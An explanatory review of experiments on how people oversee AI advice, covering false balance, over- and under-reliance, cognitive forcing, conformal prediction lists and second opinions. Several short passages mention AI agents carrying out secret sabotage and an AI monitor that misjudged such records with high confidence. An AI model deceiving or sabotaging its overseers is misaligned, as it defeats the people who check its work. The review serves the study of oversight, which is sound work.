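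Naming the missing possibilities is the remedy with the clearest support. Students who saw the full tree gave the three causes missing from tree A a total of 39%. If overseers have to think of the missing causes themselves, it is better to ask them for a few than for many. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with fewer causes gave "other" a larger share than people who came up with more. Those who came up with more found the task harder and seem to have concluded that other causes must be uncommon, much like the people who struggled to list ten ways a war could have gone differently. People who knew the subject well relied more on the causes they recalled than on how hard it was to recall them.

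An overseer can sometimes spot a missing hypothesis by checking whether the evidence is unlikely under every hypothesis shown. Suppose a patient's test results would occur 2% of the time under diagnosis A and 1% of the time under B. A display that only compares the two will favour A by 2 to 1. But if a third diagnosis, C, would produce those results 40% of the time, Bayes' rule makes C 75% likely, even with a base rate of only 10% for C and 45% each for A and B. The low figures for A and B are a sign that a diagnosis may be missing, but the overseer can see them only if the tool shows how well each diagnosis fits the evidence, as well as which fits better.

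### Equal space for unequal cases

A drawback of adding hypotheses to a screen is that people may take an unlikely possibility more seriously once someone has described it. Slovic and colleagues mention scientists who raised hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA research and came to regret it, because people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

Journalists face a version of this problem called *false balance*, in which a report gives similar weight to two views even though the evidence strongly favours one. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles. Some articles included claims for and against the scientifically discredited link between vaccines and autism. Others argued for only one side or were about something else. People who read the balanced articles were less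 certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, which seemed to account for their uncertainty.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that reading a contrarian view made people think scientists agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference.

Readers of a news article may not know how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave about 400 people this information. He showed them a statement on economics and the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. For instance, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules. Some people also read a short comment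 from one economist on each side.

Everyone then judged how much the economists agreed. In one question, they estimated the probability that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. For the carbon tax, that probability is about 87%, based on the percentages on the screen.

When the economists were nearly unanimous, people who read the two comments along with the percentages perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

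Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked a film, and some also read its best and worst reviews. Those who read the two reviews were slightly worse at separating films the critics agreed were good from films that had divided them. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where people had to rate each review before judging the film. If reading the two sides more attentively makes the distortion worse, overseers who read carefully could be more vulnerable to it.

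One explanation is that people adjust too little for how the evidence was selected. Koehler's participants knew they were reading the best and worst reviews. Similarly, people in an earlier study knew that the prison guard in an interview had been picked for his unusual cruelty, but they still thought worse of guards in general.

The same problem arises when an AI is instructed to argue for a second answer. It would do so for any question, so the existence of the second argument is no reason to doubt the first answer. A rival argument is more informative if the AI shows one only when some of its own attempts reached the other answer, as with the assistant that tries each question ten times.

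An overseer can test for false balance by asking the AI a few questions with obvious answers. If it still argues both sides at similar length and with similar confidence, the overseer can't use that balance to judge how close a question is.

The most common remedy researchers have tested is to tell readers where the weight of evidence lies. According to *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), Northwestern University's summary of the climate experiments, people gave deniers less weight when they read about the expert consensus. But Koehler's results show that even exact percentages don't remove the problem completely. He suggests presenting the percentages more vividly, and cites an experiment on vaccines in which figures worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

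*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) compared three other remedies in experiments with 887 people, nearly all of them students in Germany. Participants read about an invented disease, then watched a mock television discussion in which a speaker questioned the safety of the disease's vaccine and the honesty of health authorities. The discussion made people less willing to get vaccinated.

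- Inviting five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each, made no reliable difference. This was true even when all the guests spoke, although the total number of arguments stayed the same.
- A short explanation of false balance before the discussion reduced the harm to people's willingness to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. It didn't tell them whether the discussion they were about to see was an example. Its effect on their general attitude to the vaccine was clear in only one of the two experiments that used it.
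- A rebuttal by a supporter of the vaccine reduced the harm more than the warning did on every measure.

Viewers who saw no rebuttal heard only the vaccine's opponent, so the rebuttal result doesn't show that debate is better than two separate arguments. The comparison resembles the one between debate and consultancy, where hearing a second side also helped.

These remedies can't be applied directly to AI advice, because the researchers knew which side was right and designed each remedy to favour it. An overseer doesn't know which side is right. The closest equivalent is to show how confident the AI is in each answer, which would correct false balance when the AI is right but encourage over-reliance when it is wrong.

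### Facts that don't help

A case can also contain too much evidence. Citing a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, Koehler describes the *dilution effect*, in which people who see useful evidence mixed with useless evidence make less extreme judgments than people who see only the useful evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, useless evidence should change nothing. In the earlier made-up example of a skin lesion, bleeding makes one diagnosis 75% likely if the starting odds are even, and itching should not change that figure. But if a doctor averages the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up, useless facts lower the probability. Bleeding has a weight of 1.1 and two useless facts have weights of zero, so the average is about 0.37, which corresponds to a probability of only 59%.

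Koehler considered whether dilution might explain his own results, since two opposed comments could cancel out and act as padding. In two of the film experiments, another group read a pair of typical, middling reviews instead. These reviews didn't clearly make people worse at telling the films apart, so he thinks dilution is a less likely explanation. The evidence against it isn't strong, though, because in both experiments this group's results fell between those of the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either.

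People can also make the opposite mistake and count useless evidence as support, as they did in the graffiti experiment. An overseer can guard against both mistakes by checking whether each fact could appear unchanged in the rival case, just as the same opening words appear in both Lojban sentences.

Two formats make this check easier. Filling in an ACH table made British analysts much better at judging which facts were useful, though their final probabilities were no more accurate. A chart of weights of evidence shows the reader which facts are useless, because they get no bar. People made better judgments with such a chart in the house-price experiment, but that study didn't test whether this was because useless facts had no bar.

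### One model writing both sides

When the same AI writes the case for each answer, one case is often better than the other. This could be because that answer is true and has better evidence behind it, or because the AI is biased towards that answer and argues for it more skilfully.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations only by looking at the AI's mistakes, because the true answer and the preferred answer are the same whenever the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and the overseer always picks the more convincing case. The table compares the results if the preferred case is more convincing 70% of the time with the results if the true case is more convincing 70% of the time.

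| | Preferred case wins 70% | True case wins 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 70% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 70% |

In the first column, the overseer accepts the AI's wrong answers as often as its right ones, so reading both cases hasn't helped the overseer tell them apart. In the second, the overseer catches 70% of the AI's mistakes.

True answers seem to have some advantage. GPT-4o changed more minds when it argued for true claims about COVID-19 than for false ones, and a modest majority of the people who read Claude's debates chose the true statement.

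These advantages are much smaller than the one in the older experiment where GPT-4 argued about stories. The tasks differed too much to establish a trend, but overseers shouldn't count on false cases being easy to spot.

It is harder to tell how much a model's preference for one answer affects its arguments. That preference may explain why people chose so badly from Claude's shuffled lists of answers, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. A model's mistakes can also distort the evidence it offers, as in the house-price study.

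A more promising change is to make the model argue as well as it can for whichever side it has to defend. Training models to win debates made judges more accurate, and so did selecting the most persuasive argument for each side. But neither result shows that the model's preference stopped affecting how well it argued.

An overseer who reads one pair of arguments can see which side offers specific, checkable facts, but can't tell whether the weaker case is weak because it is false or because the model argued it poorly. An organisation can find out by taking questions with known answers and having reviewers who don't know the subject read both cases and pick the more convincing one. If they usually pick the answer the model favoured, even when it was wrong, the second case isn't giving overseers the help they need.

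## Is the method worth using when the AI is usually right?

The method is probably not worth using for every case. If an AI is right 95% of the time, there are few mistakes to catch, and a format that makes people doubt the AI will mostly make them doubt right answers. It may still be worth using where the AI's confidence is low, or where accepting a mistake would do far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

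### The break-even point

In a yes-or-no choice, an overseer can be right by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. If *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *u* is under-reliance and *o* is over-reliance, then

probability that the overseer is right = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o).

In the house-price experiment, Le and colleagues found under-reliance of 17.8% and over-reliance of 73.9% when people saw a recommendation, compared with 24.4% and 53.3% when they saw evidence for every option. If the AI is right half the time, the formula gives 54% for showing a recommendation (0.5 × 0.822 + 0.5 × 0.261) and 61% for showing evidence for every option (0.5 × 0.756 + 0.5 × 0.467).

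The next table repeats the calculation for better AIs and adds an overseer who accepts every answer unread.

| AI right | Accept everything | Recommendation | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 61% |
| 66% | 66% | 63% | 66% |
| 76% | 76% | 69% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% | 73% |
| 95% | 95% | 79% | 74% |

Showing overseers evidence for every option works better than showing them a recommendation until the AI is right about 76% of the time. But once the AI is right more than about 66% of the time, accepting every answer without review works better than showing the evidence. Between those two accuracies, a researcher who compared only the two displays would correctly find that the evidence helps, even though the overseer would do better by not reviewing the answers.

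These figures are only a rough guide because the experiment had three price ranges, so someone who correctly rejected "low" could still choose the wrong one of the other two. If only half of such rejections led to the right answer, showing evidence for every option would stop being better than giving a recommendation once the AI was right 61% of the time, rather than 76%.

The reliance rates would also change with the AI's accuracy. People in the experiment saw an AI that was wrong half the time, and half of its answers were close calls. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would probably reject fewer right answers, so the 74% in the last row may be too low. They would probably also miss more of the wrong ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.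 In one experiment, only 10% of the items were targets, and people missed more than half of them. A majority vote made this worse, because most people were wrong.

Recent experience with the AI seems to matter too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. Right after a task the agent had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When the agent had done one task correctly since the failure, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but people supervising a reliable AI may stop looking for defects very quickly.

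### When some mistakes cost more than others

Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 plans as safe and is right about 950 of them. At the rates above, the overseer's mistakes would be:

| | Safe plans blocked | Unsafe plans let through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 |
| Recommendation | 169 | 37 |
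| Evidence for every option | 232 | 27 |

Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every option stops about 10 more unsafe plans and blocks 63 more safe ones. It is therefore worth using only if letting an unsafe plan through costs more than about six times as much as blocking a safe one. In general, the cost ratio has to exceed

[a / (1 − a)] × (increase in under-reliance / decrease in over-reliance).

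The first part grows quickly as the AI improves, from 19 when the AI is right 95% of the time to 99 when it is right 99% of the time. This raises the required ratio from about 6 to about 32.

A threshold of six is also too low if the overseer could simply accept every plan. Compared with accepting everything, an overseer with the evidence stops 23 unsafe plans but also blocks 232 safe ones, so the evidence is worth using only if accepting an unsafe plan is at least about ten times as bad as blocking a safe one. If it is more than about 27 times as bad, the overseer would do better to block every plan, because even with the evidence they accept more than half of the unsafe ones.

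The threshold would be different for other experiments. Si and colleagues used true-or-false claims, so their results don't have the problem of the third option. When people saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation, under-reliance rose by 14 points and over-reliance fell by 21. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, showing both sides is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about 13 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

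It isn't unusual for accepting a wrong answer from the AI to do at least ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong diagnosis can be disastrous, while rejecting a correct one does little harm if the overseer then only orders another scan or asks a colleague. The ratio is much lower if the overseer instead discards the AI's answer and acts on their own guess.

### People and AI together

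People helped by an AI often do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone.

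When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at correcting the AI on the questions where they most need its help.

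Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the results, while the researchers checked small samples. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

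Neither analysis separates out formats that present rival answers, so these formats could do better than average. The update gives some reason to hope that design matters. People gained more from AI that gave explanations, and combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. But these comparisons are between different experiments, which also differed in many other ways.

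*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps explain why good advice can do harm. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the harm done when the person combines the advice with that knowledge badly. The main example is a person who treats the AI's view as independent of their own when both rest on the same evidence.

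A doctor and an AI may both base a diagnosis on the same blood test. If the doctor takes the AI's agreement as further evidence, the doctor counts the test twice. Seeing the AI's evidence could help the doctor notice this, although people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) often counted repeated evidence twice anyway.

In the model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at combining its advice with their own knowledge, the AI alone eventually does best. But the model assumes that the AI and the person have the same goal, so this result doesn't mean overseers become useless. An organisation that worries about an AI deceiving it can't make that assumption.

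### Saving it for uncertain cases

An organisation could accept the AI's confident answers and send only the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tried this with an AI that checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that matched its most common verdict.

Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and evidence but not its verdict.

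Showing evidence for every option might work well on cases like these. At the house-price rates, if the AI were right 60.5% of the time, its overseer would be right 64% of the time with this evidence and 60% with a recommendation. The AI would also be wrong in about 40% of the cases that people saw, instead of 12%, which might keep them alert.

The gain from using human verdicts may be a little smaller on new sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the sentences they tested. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong.

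Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on 952 harder and more varied questions, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the majority of people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

The AI's confidence scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. When one right and one wrong answer to these questions were picked at random, the right one had the higher score about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. For a selection of uncertain questions from the whole set, the figure was up to 81%. On one set of records of AI agents, some of which had carried out secret sabotage, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident.

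This is a serious limitation, because people could have helped most on some of the deception questions. People tended to notice familiar kinds of fraud and manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting malicious links and small departures from instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each kind of question to whichever of the two is better at it. That wouldn't require the AI to detect its own errors, but this pattern of strengths comes from a small number of cases and needs testing.

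It is also unclear how much the display adds once the right cases reach people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied online fact-checking and found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people along with its prediction. But showing people the prediction added a negligible amount to the gain from dividing up the cases. Jain and colleagues gained a further 2 points by showing evidence, so evidence may be more useful than a prediction in such cases.

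A less drastic option is to show people every case but vary the display. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions systems that explain alternative answers only when the AI's confidence is low. These systems, too, would show no alternative when the AI is confidently wrong.

Selecting cases by their stakes avoids this problem, since an organisation often knows in advance which decisions would cause serious harm if they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that involving people in radiology and bail decisions may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that those people prevent some of the rare disasters. The argument for this approach rests mostly on arithmetic like that above, and still needs an experiment showing that people catch the most harmful mistakes in particular,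 not just more mistakes of every kind.

### What a fair trial would include

A trial should report how well the AI does alone. In the 2026 update, 451 experiments compared people with and without AI, but only 54 also measured the AI by itself. Without that measurement, Recchia and colleagues' trial would look like a success, because talking to the model made participants much more accurate, but they still did slightly worse than the model alone.

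A study of the method should also include people working without the AI, to show whether the AI helps and whether people know anything it doesn't. Another group should see only the AI's recommendation, so that researchers can tell whether the rival evidence adds anything to ordinary advice.

In a trial, the AI's error rate should be realistic, and people should know its record if they would know it at work. When the AI is usually right, this requires a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 74% to 53%, researchers need about 85 judgments of wrong answers in each group, even if every judgment is independent. That takes 170 judgments per group when the AI is wrong half the time, but 1,700 when it is wrong 5% of the time. Researchers prefer an AI that makes many mistakes because the trial can be smaller. Such a trial can still show how people catch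 errors, but not how often they would catch them at work.

Researchers should measure time as well. At the speeds in the income experiment, someone could review about 137 cases with a recommendation in the time it takes to review 100 with evidence. If reviewers are scarce, the evidence has to improve their decisions enough to make up for the cases they never reach.

The participants matter too. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A trial should also last long enough for people to become practised. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters improved with experience until even the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards the AI's verdict began to do harm. Testing only beginners could therefore lead people to choose a display that experienced reviewers would do better without.

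## Do other ways of prompting overseers to think work better?

Other methods probably don't work better than showing overseers the case for rival answers, although few experiments have compared them directly. An organisation could make overseers think before they see the AI's answer, give them a list of likely answers without arguments, or show them that someone else disagrees. Some of these methods reduce over-reliance, but they tend to increase under-reliance too. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that attempts to improve people's reliance on AI succeeded in seven studies, backfired in five and had no explicit effect in six.

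An ordinary explanation can instead make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. When GPT-4 was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 71% of the time if they saw only its verdict, and 77% if they also read its reasons. Reading the reasons made people less likely to reject correct advice, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy, and they took about 11 seconds per case rather than 6.

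The same people made the same mistakes 53% of the time without any advice. Much of what researchers count as over-reliance may therefore occur because people and the AI find the same cases hard. Making people less deferential won't fix those mistakes unless it also helps them work out the answer.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept an AI's answer. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, people picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time.

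Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. These three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows the results for the first step, choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
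|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but undid less than half of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't report under-reliance, but it probably rose. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions it got right.

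People rated the forcing designs as more complex. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, participants disliked them, and those who benefited most already tended to enjoy thinking hard. People who liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An organisation that chose a display by asking overseers which they preferred could easily pick one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

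Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

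Deciding before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. On the last ten recordings, people who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the groups over-relied on it 48% and 35% of the time. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but cognitive forcing is meant to reduce over-reliance, and here the group that had decided first over-relied more.

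The participants' unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the AI must have led some of them to abandon correct answers. They became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who had heard about the AI's excellent record doubted themselves when it disagreed with them. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. A hospital that recorded first answers might still have caught the malfunction, because its doctors and the AI would have disagreed more and more often.

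*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing also failed in an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three designs tested reduced the bias that AI recommendations caused among the 373 participants. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need the prompt most.

### Asking better questions

Forcing people to spend time on a problem doesn't guarantee they will think about the right part of it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

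One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

People who examined the assumptions over-relied least, and people who answered the "what if" questions over-relied most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their results show only that it works better than asking "what if".

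People nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. Those questions are closer to considering an alternative, but imagining a different plan may distract people from the mistake in the existing one. For the Lojban translation, asking what the AI's answer assumes would lead a reviewer straight to the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*.

Another approach is to show only part of the AI's reasoning, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance.

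But showing the whole answer sometimes works better than withholding part of it. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that complete solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than partial solutions did. It also describes five experiments, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A complete route through a network is easy to check by adding up the distances. For a task like that, an overseer may need the full working more than a rival argument.

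Miller raises a different objection, that cognitive forcing still explains only the AI's own answer and so gives people no help with the alternatives they are supposed to consider.

The house-price experiment supports him. It tested a kind of cognitive forcing that hid the model's prediction and showed only the evidence for it. This reduced over-reliance about as much as showing evidence for every price range did, but it led to much more under-reliance.

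None of these experiments compares deciding first with reading rival arguments, but an organisation could use both. In the experiment on law, medicine and Lojban, reading both arguments made people defer less to the model even though everyone had already given their own answer.

### Lists that get longer when the AI is unsure

A simpler display lists the likely answers without the arguments. Doctors already use lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, called differential diagnoses. But if an AI always lists three answers, the list looks the same whether the AI's confidence is very high or very low.

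*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that varies the length of the list and controls how often the right answer is missing from it. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe a standard version. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

1. Decide how often the list may leave out the right answer, say 10% of the time.
2. Run the model on 99 cases with known answers. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave the right answer from 1. If it gave the right answer 70%, the score is 0.30.
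3. Put the 99 scores in order and find the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, list every answer with a score of 0.85 or less. These are the answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. So the score has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, which would put the right answer on the list. This is true even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

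With a 15% cutoff, if the model gives a skin lesion a 94% chance of being an ordinary mole, the list has one entry. If it gives 40% to melanoma, 30% to a mole and 20% to a third diagnosis, the list has three. A longer list indicates more uncertainty. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that lists also get longer when the user requires a stricter guarantee, and shorter when the model is better.

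The guarantee helps with missing hypotheses because it limits how often the right answer is left out. But it is an average over all cases, so long lists may still miss the right answer more often than short ones. It can also fail if a hospital starts seeing different kinds of patients, and a disease that the model has no label for will never appear on the list.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it also isn't obvious how an overseer should use the list. In the example above, a list containing melanoma and an ordinary mole could mean that the model gives them equal probabilities, or that it gives one 84% and the other 16%.

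Cresswell and colleagues tested these lists on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for less than a quarter of a second, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a list of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

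On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the varying lists than with the lists of three, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59% of the time instead of 55%. The varying lists had no consistent effect on speed.

The benefit was largest when the list contained only one answer, which is the same as a recommendation. The varying lists may have worked better mainly because people could tell from them when the model was confident, rather than because they showed more alternatives. The main experiment had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show whether people catch more errors with a list than with a recommendation. On emotions, the model alone was right 67% of the time, more often than people with either kind of list. It was also more accurate than they were on names, but not on objects.

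People chose an answer from the varying list between 92% and 99% of the time, close to how often the researchers had told them the list would contain the right answer. That is sensible on average, but it doesn't show that they could tell when the right answer was missing.

This experiment didn't compare lists with and without arguments, and neither did the earlier study that gave people Claude's most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

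### Hearing that someone disagrees

A second opinion can prompt people to doubt the AI even if it comes with no argument. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, and some also saw a second one that supposedly came from another person or another AI.

In two experiments with 944 people in total, a second opinion on every review reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance. The effect was stronger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often, and it didn't matter whether people thought the second opinion came from a human or a machine. Accuracy didn't clearly improve, and in the first experiment people took longer to decide.

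Lu and colleagues think the benefit was limited because the second opinion often disagreed when the AI was right. But an independent second opinion can still help an overseer decide which cases to check. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a second adviser 80% of the time, with two possible answers and independent mistakes. The AI is then right 97% of the time when the two agree, but only 69% of the time when they disagree, which happens in 26% of cases. The overseer should still lean towards the AI's answer when they disagree, but a closer look is much more likely to be worthwhile.

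In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion. Having this option no longer slowed people down. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. That result is promising but weaker than the others, because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't. Among everyone who had the option, rejection of the AI's right answers still tended to rise.

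Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, added reasons to the second opinion. They had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Some people saw its verdict alone. Others saw one of these displays:

- the verdict, with the words that supported it highlighted;
- the same, followed by a second model's opposite verdict and the words that supported that;
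- the first model's verdict, with highlighted words both for and against it.

The last display is a simple way of presenting competing hypotheses, so this is a direct comparison. The second model's dissent reduced over-reliance significantly more than one model's evidence for both answers did. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the displays.

The experiment can't show whether people responded to the second model's reasons or just to learning that it disagreed, because no group saw its verdict without the highlighted words. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that learning of the disagreement alone could have produced much of the effect.

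Under-reliance probably rose as well. The model was right about 12 reviews and wrong about eight, so if accuracy stayed the same, each three-point drop in over-reliance must have come with a two-point rise in under-reliance. People who saw the dissent agreed with the model about as often as another 45 people who judged the reviews without any AI. The second model seems to have cancelled the influence of the first and left people relying on their own judgment, which was right 61% of the time.

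Dissent could be more useful outside the experiment. The two models disagreed about only 10% of reviews, so a disagreement would be unusual and a reason for the overseer to be careful. Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to retrain a model until it disagrees about almost any chosen case. Overseers could then get a rival explanation whenever they wanted one, but the disagreement would no longer be a warning, because the designers would have produced it on purpose.

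### A devil's advocate in the group

When several people oversee an AI, they can average their probabilities or vote, and they can also have a language model challenge them while they talk. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) mentions a system in which the model argues either against an AI's recommendation or against the group's majority. Arguing against the recommendation targets automation bias, but if the group has already rejected the AI's advice, arguing against the majority could mean defending that advice.

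*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of assistant on 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. Each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the members had to share what they knew to identify the best one.

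GPT-5 followed the discussion in two-thirds of the groups, but didn't know the facts or the right answer. It could summarise the conversation, encourage a quiet member to speak, or suggest another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 57% of these groups, compared with 33% of the groups without GPT-5. Whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy.

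This is a large improvement, but it's unclear how much came from the devil's advocate, because the groups also got summaries and encouragement. Groups with GPT-5 were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and the researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Part of the gain could therefore come from helping people agree, which a devil's advocate wouldn't be expected to do.

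Groups that received GPT-5's messages publicly shared an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without them. A devil's advocate might help overseers in the same way if each overseer knows something different about a case. But these groups had no AI recommendation to reject, so the experiment didn't measure over-reliance. It also didn't compare GPT-5 with a display of the evidence for each candidate.

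The table compares the main alternatives with showing overseers evidence for every option. The experiments used different tasks and comparison groups, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the methods.

| What the overseer sees | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer after deciding, waiting or clicking | Lower for meals (64% to 48%), no improvement for heart recordings | Probably higher for meals | Seems more complex |
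| Questions about the AI's assumptions | No clear change | No clear change | Extra questions to answer |
| A list that is longer when the AI is less sure | Unknown | Unknown | No consistent change in time |
| A second opinion on every case | Lower | Higher | More time |
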